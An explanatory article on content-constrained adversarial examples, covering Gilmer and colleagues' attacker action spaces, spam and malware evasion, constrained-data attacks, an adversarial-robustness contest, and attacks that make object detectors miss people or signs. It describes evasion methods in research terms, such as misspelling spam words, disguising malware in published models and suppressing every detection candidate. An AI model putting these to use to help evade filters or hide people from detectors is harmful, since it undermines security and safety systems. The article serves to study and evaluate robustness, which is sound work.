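# Content-constrained adversarial inputs and their use against object detectors

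## What is a content-constrained input?

A content-constrained input is an input to a machine learning system that an attacker may build in any way, provided that it contains some required content. A spam email must carry its advert and a malicious program must run, but the attacker may change everything else about them to get past a filter. The term comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which argued that most work on defending models had assumed a far more restricted attacker, one who receives an image and may alter it only slightly. Someone who wants a camera system to miss a person or a road sign also has the wider freedom, because the person or sign must be present but the clothing, paint and surroundings can change.

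### Models, mistakes and attackers

A classifier is a model that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The number of boxes varies, so one street scene may produce twenty and another may produce none.

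Broadly defined, an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't limit the size of a change or require the input to resemble another one. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes adversarial examples as modified samples that remain similar to an original. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) separate the two ideas by calling an adversarial example "grounded" if the attacker made it from a benign sample. A content-constrained attacker may start from a benign sample but doesn't have to, so only the broad definition covers everything such an attacker can do.

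An untargeted attack on a cat picture succeeds if the classifier assigns any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the particular wrong label the attacker chose, such as "dog".

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its parameters, and can calculate how each change to the input will affect the output. A black-box attacker can learn about the model only by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model, build a white-box attack against it, and submit the result to the real system. This depends on transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was optimised against.

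A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to an image whose size, under a chosen measure, stays below a fixed limit, ε. An image is stored as a list of pixel values, and the difference between two images is another list, usually written δ. A norm is a formula that gives the size of δ as a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, the L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and the L0 measure is the number of values that changed.

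### Five action spaces

The action space is the set of inputs that an attacker can submit under the rules of the game. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five types. The starting point, which is the existing input, if any, that the attacker must modify, is important. Suppose an attacker must submit a picture of a cat and wants a classifier to mislabel it.

A *content-constrained input* is any input that shows the required content, and the attacker does not have to start from a given photograph. If the required content is a cat, any picture of any cat is acceptable, including a sketch, or a tabby in the corner of a collage of traffic lights. Under the stricter rule of *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker is given a photograph, say of a grey cat on a sofa, and may make only changes that no human could detect. Under *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker is given the same photograph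 but may crop it, recolour the sofa or draw a thick line across the frame, as long as the picture still clearly shows that grey cat. An *unconstrained input* can be anything, including pure noise.

These four fit inside one another. Every picture that nobody can tell from the original photograph still shows the grey cat, every picture of the grey cat shows a cat, and every picture of a cat is a picture. An attacker with a larger action space can therefore always copy one with a smaller space, so a model cannot truly be safer against the attacker with the larger space. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for published results in which a defence appears to do better against a strictly stronger attacker. They treat it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete, perhaps because the attack algorithm got stuck.

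The remaining action space is *non-suspicious input*, which is anything that would look to a human like a real input. It doesn't fit into the sequence because it only partly overlaps the content-preserving and content-constrained sets. For example, a holiday snapshot of an empty beach arouses no suspicion but contains no cat, while a cat pasted onto neon stripes contains a cat but looks deliberately manipulated. The non-suspicious set does contain the whole indistinguishable set, provided that the original photograph looked genuine.

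Physical limits, such as having to print the picture and hold it in front of a camera, leave an attacker fewer options under each of the five rules but do not change the rules.

### Two formulas

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty defence papers and found a common set of rules in nearly all of them. The attacker in those papers solves, at least approximately, this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

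Here x is the starting image, drawn at random from the data, and y is its true label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker searches for the δ that raises the loss most without exceeding the limit ε. Researchers then report how often the model mislabels x + δ across a test set.

For the content-constrained case Gilmer and colleagues give a description in words and no equation. In matching notation it would read:

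find any x with C(x) = 1 that the model gets wrong

The content check, C, returns 1 if the payload (the required content) is present and 0 if it is absent. A person can perform the check by looking for the cat, or a program can by running a file. Sometimes a physical fact determines the result, such as whether somebody is standing in front of the camera.

In the first line, x is given and the attacker chooses only δ, whereas in the second the attacker searches for x itself. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) defines a threat model as a function that takes in images and returns the set of images that the attacker may submit in their place. Under this definition, the function for a norm-bounded attack returns a small ball around the input image. For a content-constrained attack, the function is constant and returns the same set of all cat pictures for every input.

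The second formula also doesn't use addition, which matters outside vision. *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modelling* (2019) points out that x + δ makes sense only where the inputs have a well-defined addition, and text has none. One can still check the content of text, such as whether a sentence contains an offer to sell watches.

The first formula is easy to compute because a norm takes one line of code, whereas C may have no formula at all. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that no obvious function decides whether a change has preserved an image's content, and that some of the best available measures of similarity between images are themselves deep neural networks, the same kind of model that these inputs attack. Researchers chose the norm partly for convenience, but it is not a good approximation even of the indistinguishable rule, which it most resembles.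 Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a human viewer but, for most images, a large one under any of these norms.

### What people still have to judge

Gilmer and colleagues note that human perception may play no part in some content-constrained attacks. In others, a person looks at the input and makes a decision about it.

A content-constrained input must keep its content recognisable to a human viewer, however strange the rest of the picture looks. For example, an attack using a picture of a cat succeeds if a person can still recognise the cat and the classifier answers "lorry". The picture doesn't have to resemble an original closely or seem genuine, so the attack can succeed even if the viewer sees at once that someone has tampered with it.

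Viewers sometimes want the attacker to succeed. In one of the paper's scenarios, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade an automated copyright filter. The audience will tolerate odd cropping, a wide border or a film of somebody else's television, as long as they can follow the fight. This is content-preserving perturbation, because the pirate must show that particular match, but viewers may accept noticeable changes to a content-constrained input for the same reason. The paper's "content troll" is a closer example, because the troll wants to get objectionable material of any sort onto a social media service and does not mind if the alterations are obvious.

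Gilmer and colleagues count payload-constrained inputs, such as malware, as part of the same category. No human need judge whether these inputs meet the constraint, because malware either performs its function on the victim's machine or fails to.

Unlike the boxing pirate and the content troll, some attackers depend on deceiving people. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who alters harmless images and releases them online, so that the safety filter of an AI service will wrongly block users who later upload them. Its threat model requires the alterations to be imperceptible, since users who noticed tampering would stop passing the images on.

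Fenaux and Kerschbaum try to cover all five action spaces with a single concept from cryptography, the distinguisher. This is a function that is meant to output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for benign ones, with abilities no greater than those of a human or a real human-made system. It works well when someone is looking for tampering. It suits the content-constrained case less well, because an image of a cat on neon stripes can satisfy C and still be so obviously adversarial that any sensible distinguisher outputs 1. The distinguisher and C test for different things, and the second formula needs only C.

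### Email spam and malware

Spam is among the oldest cases in the field. NIST dates the first demonstrations against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004, nine years before the results on image networks that made adversarial examples famous. The spammer wants the filter to label a message "not spam", and the content constraint is that the message must still deliver the advert to whoever opens it. Spammers write their messages from scratch. A common trick was to misspell the words that filters associate with spam, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a defence specifically against it. Other spammers move the advert into an attached image. The content constraint limits how far a spammer can misspell a product name, because readers must still recognise it.

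Such tricks work because a filter and a reader respond to different features of the same message. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example while explaining how an attacker might corrupt a filter's training data. "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" is a sales pitch, while "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" is closer to a warning. A filter that looks only at individual words cannot tell them apart.

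The same paper contains an early version of the distinction between a content constraint and an imposed starting point. Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by whether they interfere with training, whether they let hostile inputs in or keep legitimate ones out, and how specific they are. On this last scale, a spammer may need to disguise one chosen message, or may be satisfied to get any spam through. The first spammer has a starting point and must preserve its content. The second is content-constrained and has an easier task, because with a large stock of variants the attack succeeds if the filter misses any one of them. Barreno and colleagues call the first kind of attack "targeted" and the second "indiscriminate". Their use of "targeted", for attacks that must get a particular input through, is easily confused with the now standard sense, which is an attack that must produce a particular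 wrong label.

Malware doesn't need to make sense to a human reader. Its author controls the whole file and needs a program that compiles, runs and does its harm. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vast range of code changes preserves a program's essential function, and that sophisticated malware authors already exploit this with polymorphic viruses, which encrypt their payload and randomise the routine that decrypts it. Two of the defence papers in their survey nevertheless assumed an attacker who takes a random malicious file and changes only a few entries in the defender's list of features. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that an attacker would accept this restriction. Operators of statistical malware detectors seem to agree, since they often assume that a motivated attacker can fool the detectors, and use them against known malware families or to sort files for human analysts.

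The payload does not have to be a conventional program. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) considers attackers who hide malicious code in machine learning models and publish them on public platforms. The code must execute when a victim loads or runs the model, but the attacker can change anything else about the file to disguise it, and can test the disguise against static scanners before publishing. The attack follows the same logic even if the scanners contain no learned model.

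### Constraints on data that are not images

Almost any grid of pixel values is a valid image. Other kinds of data must follow rules, and researchers have worked extensively to write these down. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from network traffic. TCP and UDP are two protocols for sending data, and only a TCP connection can carry TCP flags. A record of a UDP connection with TCP flags therefore describes something that could not have happened, and a system that checks for this could reject it.

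Their method learns such rules from data. It starts with every rule that could be formulated over the features and deletes each one that a recorded observation breaks, so the remaining rules are consistent with all the observations. When they checked the output of standard attack algorithms on network intrusion and phishing data against these rules, up to 82% of the adversarial examples were invalid.

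*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) has the analyst write the rules by hand, in a small formal language of comparisons, sums and products joined by "and" and "or". In one of its datasets, which contains loan applications, the monthly instalment I must equal L·R(1+R)^T / ((1+R)^T − 1), where L is the amount, R the interest rate and T the number of months. The framework converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the violation. For an equation, the penalty is the absolute difference between the two sides. For "a is at most b", it is a − b or zero, whichever is larger. An attack algorithm can subtract these penalties from the loss it maximises, or reduce them to zero as a separate objective.

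Counting only valid examples greatly changes an attack's measured success. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, moves the input step by step in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a limit, ε. Against a neural network that judged loan applications, PGD flipped 22% of the rejections it was tried on, but none of the altered applications obeyed the rules. Against a detector of botnet traffic, it fooled the model every time but again produced no valid examples. A genetic search that optimized for misclassification, small changes and validity together found valid adversarial examples in 97% of the loan cases and all of the botnet cases. Against random forests, another type of model, the same search succeeded in 42% of the loan cases and 5% of the botnet cases.

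Researchers disagree about whether such rules protect a model, and Ryan Sheatsley and Patrick McDaniel have reached both conclusions. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2020) reported misclassification rates above 95% and concluded that constraints do not appear to make a domain robust. A 2021 paper by Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues reported that enforcing the learned rules restored up to 34% of accuracy, and called constrained domains naturally more robust than images. The loan and botnet figures suggest that the results differ partly because the rules' apparent protection depends heavily on whether the attack takes them into account from the start.

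These rules are also only half of a content check. Sheatsley and colleagues separate domain constraints from the adversary's goal. A valid network connection that carries no attack is useless to an attacker, as is a valid program that does nothing. For this kind of data, C(x) = 1 requires both that x could exist and that it does what the attacker needs.

The closest published formula to this is for what the security literature calls problem-space attacks, where the attacker edits the real object, such as a program file, instead of the list of numbers, or features, that the model computes from it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write z for the object and T for a sequence of edits. The attacker looks for the shortest T that makes the model assign the desired label to the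 features of T(z) while T(z) satisfies a set of conditions γ, which can include plausibility and preserved meaning. Realistic attacks of this kind are slow. In their tests, an attack that edited actual malware files took 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD on the feature list.

All of these formulations still start from an existing input z (a loan application, connection or file) and measure the distance from it. Their success rates therefore apply to an attacker with less freedom than a content constraint allows. An attacker free to write a new program might succeed more often.

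### Three questions that place an attack

The five action spaces differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input, whether an observer must remain unsuspicious, and what the input must contain. The scenarios in the table are from Gilmer and colleagues.

| Scenario | Given starting point? | Unsuspicious observer? | What must be present? | Action space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated boxing match | Yes, the broadcast | No, the viewers are willing | That match, in watchable form | Content-preserving |
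| Hidden command to a voice assistant, with people in the room | No | Yes, anyone listening | Nothing beyond innocuous-sounding audio | Non-suspicious |
| Email spam | No | No | An advert | Content-constrained |
| Malware | No | No | Code that does its harm | Content-constrained (payload) |
| Unlocking a stolen phone by its face recognition | No | No | Nothing | Unconstrained |

The questions are independent, so they allow combinations that the list of five doesn't name. For example, a picture might have to show a cat and also pass as an ordinary photograph. The questions can also lead to a different label for an attack than its own paper would give it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* describes an attacker who commits to imperceptible changes, which sounds like the indistinguishable rule. But the attacker can choose which harmless image to alter, and people who see it online will seldom have the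 original for comparison, so an image that merely looked normal would probably work just as well.

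## Why does the setting fit image classification poorly?

Most research on adversarial examples is about image classifiers that return one label per picture, and content constraints suit these models poorly for four reasons. A picture can contain both the required object and something else that would justify a different label equally well. An attacker who may submit any picture can search for one that the model already gets wrong. No program can reliably check whether the required object is present, so people have to do it. If the attacker isn't given a starting image, researchers have no test set on which to calculate a success rate. Only the first problem is specific to single-label classifiers, and it disappears when the model instead answers a yes-or-no question about the content.

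### One label for the whole picture

A collage of traffic lights with a tabby in one corner passes the content check for a cat. If the classifier labels it "traffic light", that is hard to call an error, because traffic lights fill most of the picture and the classifier can give only one label.

C_cat checks that an image contains a cat, and C_light checks that it contains a traffic light. The collage satisfies both. If a classifier returns "traffic light", an attacker who had to submit a cat wins, and if it returns "cat", an attacker who had to submit a traffic light wins. Any label lets at least one of them win, and the same would be true if a person had to answer in one word. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a useful threat model should be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence always succeeds. Pasting a second, larger object beside the first comes close to always succeeding.

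Research on small perturbations avoids this difficulty by fixing the label in advance. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that it is hard to define a mistake in object recognition, and philosophically difficult to name the true class of an image that does not show a real object. The paper therefore compares the model's answer with the label people gave the clean starting image. A photograph of a cat with faint noise added still counts as a cat because the original did. A collage assembled from scratch has no clean original to take a label from.

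Adversarial patches, visible optimised patterns confined to one region of an image or object, show how far the ambiguity extends. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mane and colleagues, 2017) describes printable patches that cause a classifier to ignore the other items in a scene and report a class of the attacker's choice. In one demonstration, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the experimenters put a sticker of a "toaster" patch on the table, it returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

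Even the first answer was only one of two correct labels, since "notebook" would also have been accurate. *Adversarial Patch* describes the pattern as "extremely salient" to the network, so one could argue that the model correctly named the most prominent item. This defence is reasonable if the sticker is a recognisable picture of a toaster. It fails if people see only an abstract pattern, because the scene then contains no toaster and the label is wrong whichever object is considered the main one.

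This suggests a stricter rule for untargeted attacks. If r is the label the model returns, the attack succeeds only if the picture contains a cat (C_cat(x) = 1) and doesn't contain the object r refers to (C_r(x) = 0). The collage would then fail and the abstract sticker would succeed. The rule removes most of the ambiguity, but somebody now has to check the picture for two things.

### Pictures that the model already gets wrong

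An attacker who may submit any picture of a cat does not have to design anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits a random, unaltered image from the data and hopes that the model will mislabel it. Every defence in their survey was vulnerable, because each model made some errors on its test set. Many of the defences increased that error rate, which made those models more vulnerable to this attack than undefended ones.

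The random draw makes this attacker depend on luck, while a content-constrained attacker can keep trying new pictures. If a model mislabels a proportion e of ordinary cat pictures, the chance that at least one of n independently chosen pictures will fool it is 1 − (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 300 pictures has a 95% chance of success. The attacker can then submit the successful picture again.

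People have fooled image classifiers for fun. One target was Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog and is reasonably accurate on ordinary pictures. Gilmer and colleagues found examples on Twitter. Some were staged, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but others were plain photographs of things like a granola bar or a traffic cone. The users apparently had no expertise in machine learning, and they did not need to know anything about the model's design or training data.

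Trying pictures at random becomes impractical if errors are very rare. If a model misclassifies one picture in a hundred million, an attacker would have to try a hundred million on average to find an error. A more capable attacker can search for errors instead. Gilmer and others had earlier shown, for models trained on one synthetic dataset, that such an attacker could reliably find errors even when the test error rate was below one in a hundred million.

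A successful attack under a content constraint may therefore prove only that the model is imperfect, which its test results had already shown. This makes the setting less interesting for research on attack methods, but it doesn't make the threat less real. Spam filters and malware detectors also make mistakes, so the objection isn't specific to images. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that designers should assume a higher test error makes a system less secure.

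Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, gives a different view in his own section. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, a simple white-box attack. The inputs it can produce occupy zero volume in the space of all images, but for most undefended models they very probably include an error.

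Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. The paper reproduces a comparison involving adversarial logit pairing, a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The defence was worth using only if attackers using one particular norm-bounded method would be present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation could be done for the test set attack, but what an attacker risks with each attempt would also matter. A social media site might ban a user after one prohibited upload, whereas someone with a private copy of the model can keep testing pictures.

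### Checking the content

Gilmer and colleagues describe the norm limit as a way of propagating labels without human judges. If people have labelled one image as a cat, researchers assume that every image within distance ε of it is also a cat, so a program can score any number of altered images. This works for only a small fraction of possible images. The researchers who introduced the measure intended it as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped its solutions would work elsewhere. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimise the measure directly and do not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack.

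A program cannot easily check a content constraint on images. To check that an image contains a cat, for example, it would have to recognise cats in every style, size and setting, even when attackers try to fool it. Such a program could be used as the classifier, which would solve the original problem. If the checking program is imperfect and disagrees with the classifier, a person still has to decide which of them is wrong.

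For very simple images, researchers can write a partial check by hand, as Gilmer and colleagues did for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They tested the leading MNIST defence at the time, by Madry and colleagues, which aimed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues counted a pixel as foreground if it was within two steps, horizontally and vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. Their attack could change the remaining pixels, the background, in any way. The defence had 0% robustness against this attack. The altered images were so far from the originals that any norm limit large enough to cover them would also cover images of other digits, so better defences of the same type would be unlikely to help.

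Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It required no access to the model's weights, architecture or training data, and it needed a median of only six queries to find an error.

In both tests, the attacker had to start from a given digit and preserve it, so the tests belong to the content-preserving setting, which is stricter than a content constraint. The defence would also fail under a content constraint, because an attacker who may submit any picture of a 7 can always take the given 7 and fill in its background. The figures do not apply directly, however. It typically takes six queries to attack a digit that somebody else chose, and an attacker who could choose an easy one might need fewer.

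The background rule also depends on MNIST images being simple, with a digit drawn as a bright stroke and little else. For other images, Gilmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker could mark the background by hand, so a person would again be judging the content. The random lines may need a human check even on MNIST, since a line could by chance make one digit look like another.

As a practical alternative, they propose that researchers agree on families of changes that preserve content, leave some out of training and test the model on those. They do not recommend this for content-constrained attackers, whose options vary too much between applications. Against such attackers, they advise researchers to address specific threats before trying to generalise.

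Human judges can also make mistakes about pictures they see only briefly, as the title of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* indicates. The paper points out that if a mistake means any departure from the human answer, no one could make an adversarial example for humans. Similarly, an evaluation that treats its judges' verdict as the truth can't detect their mistakes, so it matters how long they look and whether several of them agree.

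### Success rates without a starting point

The usual success rate of a norm-bounded attack is an average over given test images. Under a content constraint, the attacker is not given any images, so the only thing left to measure is whether some x with C(x) = 1 fools the model. Such an x exists for practically every image classifier, so this measure cannot show which classifiers are safer.

Researchers could instead count how many of an attack's outputs succeed. If a program generates 1,000 cat pictures and 900 fool the classifier, the 90% success rate mainly describes the program. Its operator could discard the failures, or submit one successful picture 1,000 times, and report 100% against the same classifier.

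Fenaux and Kerschbaum point out a related problem, that ordinary success rates make an attack look better if the model was already performing badly. They propose the score S² − B², where S is the attack's success rate with adversarial inputs and B is the model's error rate on benign ones. In one of their comparisons, the LGV attack succeeded against the Inception-v3 network 45.4% of the time. But the network's error rate on benign images was about 23.8%, so the attack scored only 0.149 out of 1.

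This correction works if B comes from a representative sample. But an attacker who can choose among unaltered pictures will choose ones the model misclassifies. This raises B to 1, so no attack can score above zero.

The survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum also shows how attacks without a norm limit can drop out of comparisons. Of the twenty attack papers they examined closely, they list no distance measure for four, and for a fifth they list a statistical measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Two of these five, both from 2023, are a "content-based unrestricted" attack and an attack that uses diffusion models, a type of image generator. However, the survey's performance tables cover only untargeted attacks in the indistinguishable setting, and every attack in them has a norm as its measure.

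Without a starting point, one can still measure the queries, hours or money an attacker uses before the first success, or how long a model withstands public attempts to break it.

### Attackers who do not mind being noticed

Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe all five action spaces using a distinguisher, which is part of a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker creates an input and tests it on D′, a copy or approximation of the defender's distinguisher, D. If D′ outputs 1, for "adversarial", the attacker tries again. Once an input passes, the defender applies D. If D outputs 1, the attacker loses, however the classifier would have labeled the input. Otherwise, the classifier labels the input, and in an untargeted attack the attacker wins if the label is wrong.

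An attacker therefore has to stay undetected to win. This suits an attacker who must avoid suspicion, but not the content troll, who does not mind arousing it. If the troll's picture looks altered, a human-like D will output 1 and the troll will lose the game, even though the picture may have passed the filter and reached its audience on the actual service.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that D should represent the detection capabilities of the system under attack, which allows a more generous interpretation. If the service does not check for tampering, D could output 0 for every input. The troll could then win, but the game would not require the picture to contain objectionable material. Alternatively, D could output 1 whenever the payload is missing, so that D(x) = 1 − C(x). This gives the right winner, but D would no longer separate adversarial inputs from benign ones, since an innocent photograph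 of a beach would receive a 1 and the troll's picture would receive a 0.

The game also uses a function that assigns each input its true label. A collage of a cat and traffic lights has no single true label, and changing the distinguisher would not fix this.

### Filters that answer yes or no

A filter that screens pictures before a website publishes them may only have to detect whether each picture contains X. Many image classifiers are similar and do not have to name the main object. If an attacker's picture must contain X, the correct answer is always yes, even if X is in a corner and something else fills the frame. The label and the content check then both depend only on whether X is present, so the correct label for a collage is no longer ambiguous.

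Content-constrained attacks suit classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question well. Gilmer and colleagues' content troll is a content-constrained attacker. Not Hotdog also answers a yes-or-no question, so its mistake about the traffic cone was clear. The correct answer is equally clear when an attacker wants a false alarm, as in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*.

The other difficulties remain, but a service has to deal with them anyway. Gilmer and colleagues say that a defence against the content troll must assume that the troll can start from any illicit image, so its tests should include unaltered images that the filter misses. People still have to judge the content, and users of a social media site may already do some of this by flagging posts. Measuring the number of attempts before a ban is more useful to such a site than measuring a success rate over a fixed set of images.

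### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that tried to keep the freedom of a content constraint while restoring clear labels for a classifier that names more than one kind of object. Defenders were asked to build a model that could tell birds from bicycles and would never make a confident mistake. The model could return "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers could submit any image that unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle. The organisers called these attackers "unconstrained", but they are content-constrained in the terms used here because their images had to show one of the two objects.

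Human judges decided which images were valid. An attack would succeed only if all of them agreed on the object and the model confidently returned the other label. A photograph of a bird perched on a bicycle would presumably have failed this test. The rule eliminated competing objects, but it also restricted the attacker, who could no longer paste a large bicycle beside a bird. According to Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the unanimous human labels made it possible to accept arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images.

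One confident mistake would break a defence in the contest, which did not use a success rate. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool, and teams that broke a defence would win smaller prizes. Attackers would have complete access to each model, including its code and trained parameters, and each team could submit up to ten images a day. Defenders could appeal the judges' decisions about images.

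Brown and colleagues required a model to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly, so that it could not abstain on everything. It could abstain on any number of adversarial images. They chose the task because people can reliably recognise birds and bicycles, and existing models could already classify ordinary test images perfectly. Attackers could still look for unusual photographs that a model got wrong, and the organisers listed guessing and checking as one of the available methods.

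Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. Two made norm-bounded changes to given images, and the third rotated and shifted them. The contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, reports each model's accuracy after it has abstained on a fifth of the images. A standard network trained on ImageNet photographs scored 100% on clean images and 92.2% on the rotated and shifted ones, but only 1.6% and 4.0% on the two norm-bounded attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on all three attacks.

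That result applied to attackers who had a starting point and used a fixed method. Brown and colleagues had expected some warm-up defences to work only against the chosen attacks, and intended the full contest to expose those defences. The full contest appears never to have opened. According to a notice still on the code page, the organisers are verifying the winning submission and preparing to launch. The notice dates from April 2020, according to a copy held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. As of July 2024, the index had recorded no changes to the project after September 2020.

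## What changes when the target is an object detector?

An object detector can report several objects in one image, so it doesn't have to choose between them. If a person appears in an image, the detector should return a "person" box around them, whatever else the image contains. The content constraint is therefore that the person must be present, and the attack succeeds if the detector returns no correct box for them. The attacker's task is harder in one way, because a detector considers many overlapping boxes for each object, and any of them may detect it. Even so, researchers with full knowledge of a detector could usually defeat it with very small changes to the image.

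### From image to boxes

A detector typically generates far more candidate boxes than it returns. As Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, it usually divides the image into grids of several sizes, and each cell predicts boxes for objects centred in it. Each candidate has a position and size, a probability for each class, and an objectness score, which estimates the probability that the box contains any object. Some detectors have no objectness score and rely on the class probabilities alone.

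The detector then discards every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold, which the system's owner can set. Next, it applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. For each class, NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

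During training, the detector learns to reduce a loss with three parts:

L = L_obj + L_bbox + L_class

An object detector's loss terms measure errors about whether an object exists, where it is and what class it belongs to. An attacker can try to increase any of the three.

One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO series, predict boxes and classes directly across the whole image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first use a region proposal network to pick out areas that may contain an object, then refine and classify these proposals. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. One suggested reason is that each feature in Faster R-CNN depends on a smaller area of the image than in YOLOv4, which limits the effect of a local change.

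In the Detection Transformer (DETR) and its successors, an encoder combines information from across the image, and a set of learned queries uses the result to predict objects. Each query predicts either one box or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one query, so the model learns not to produce duplicates and can do without non-maximum suppression (NMS).

### The content constraint for detection

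For a detector, the content check C(x) returns 1 if an object of class c occupies region b of the image x. The attack succeeds if C(x) = 1 and the detector returns no box that

- has class c,
- has a score above the threshold, and
- has an IoU with b of at least 0.5.

The collage of a cat and traffic lights has no single correct label for a classifier, but a detector can label each object separately. It should return a "cat" box in the corner and "traffic light" boxes elsewhere. If the "cat" box is missing, the detector has made an error, even if it found all the traffic lights.

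The IoU limit of 0.5 is a convention, and it tolerates fairly large errors in a box's position. If the detector draws a box of the right size but shifts it sideways by a third of its width, the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. With any larger shift, the attack counts as a success even though the detector has reported a person nearby. This makes sense for a car that has to steer around the person. For an alarm that sounds whenever any "person" box appears, it would be better to count the attack as a success only if the detector draws no "person" box anywhere.

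Heavy occlusion can make both the label and the box b ambiguous. If a van hides all of a pedestrian except one shoe, people may disagree about whether the picture shows a person. If a wall hides slightly more than the lower half of someone's body, they may disagree about whether b should cover the whole body or only the visible part. When b covers the whole body and the detector boxes only the visible part, the IoU is below 0.5, so a reasonable answer counts as a miss. The constraint must also rule out the trivial attack of hiding the object completely. An evaluation therefore has to state how much of the object must be visible and whether b includes the hidden parts.

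### Why suppressing one box is not enough

Suppose a detector produces three "person" candidates for the same pedestrian in an unaltered image, with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. All three fit the pedestrian well and overlap heavily. They all pass the score threshold of 0.50, but NMS keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, so the detector returns one box.

An attacker who sees only this output might try to lower the score of that box. If the score falls to 0.40, the threshold removes the box before NMS begins. The candidate at 0.80 now has the highest score, so NMS keeps it and deletes the one at 0.60. The detector still returns a correct box, with a slightly lower score. To hide the pedestrian by lowering scores, the attacker must push all three below 0.50.

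The attacker could also change a candidate's class or move its box until the IoU with b is below 0.5, but would have to defeat every good candidate in one of these ways. A detector without NMS may produce fewer duplicates to suppress, although another query could still detect the object.

Bose and Aarabi (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization* that Faster R-CNN typically produces thousands of proposals, and that if an attack deals with only some of them, the detector may find the face through the others. They therefore trained a second neural network to generate a small change for each image, penalizing it for every proposal that the detector still classified as a face and for the size of the change. On 600 test images of faces, the detector found 597 before the attack and 3 after it, at a threshold of 0.70.

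Changing the detection threshold made little difference in Bose and Aarabi's tests. The detector found 8 of the altered faces at a threshold of 0.50 and none at 0.99. A lower threshold makes vanishing attacks harder, since the attacker has to push every score down further, but it also lets through more false detections.

### Four kinds of failure

A *vanishing attack* makes a detector return no correct box for an object that is present. A *mislabelling attack* leaves the box in place but changes its class, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella". Under the constraint above, this also counts as a success against the stop sign if no correct "stop sign" box remains. A *fabrication attack* makes the detector report objects that do not exist. A *delay attack* makes the detector take longer to answer, which matters for systems that have to process video in real time.

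| Attack | What must be true of the picture | Does it need a payload? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | The object is present | Yes |
| Mislabelling | The object is present | Yes |
| Fabrication | The reported object is absent | No |
| Delay | Nothing in particular | No |

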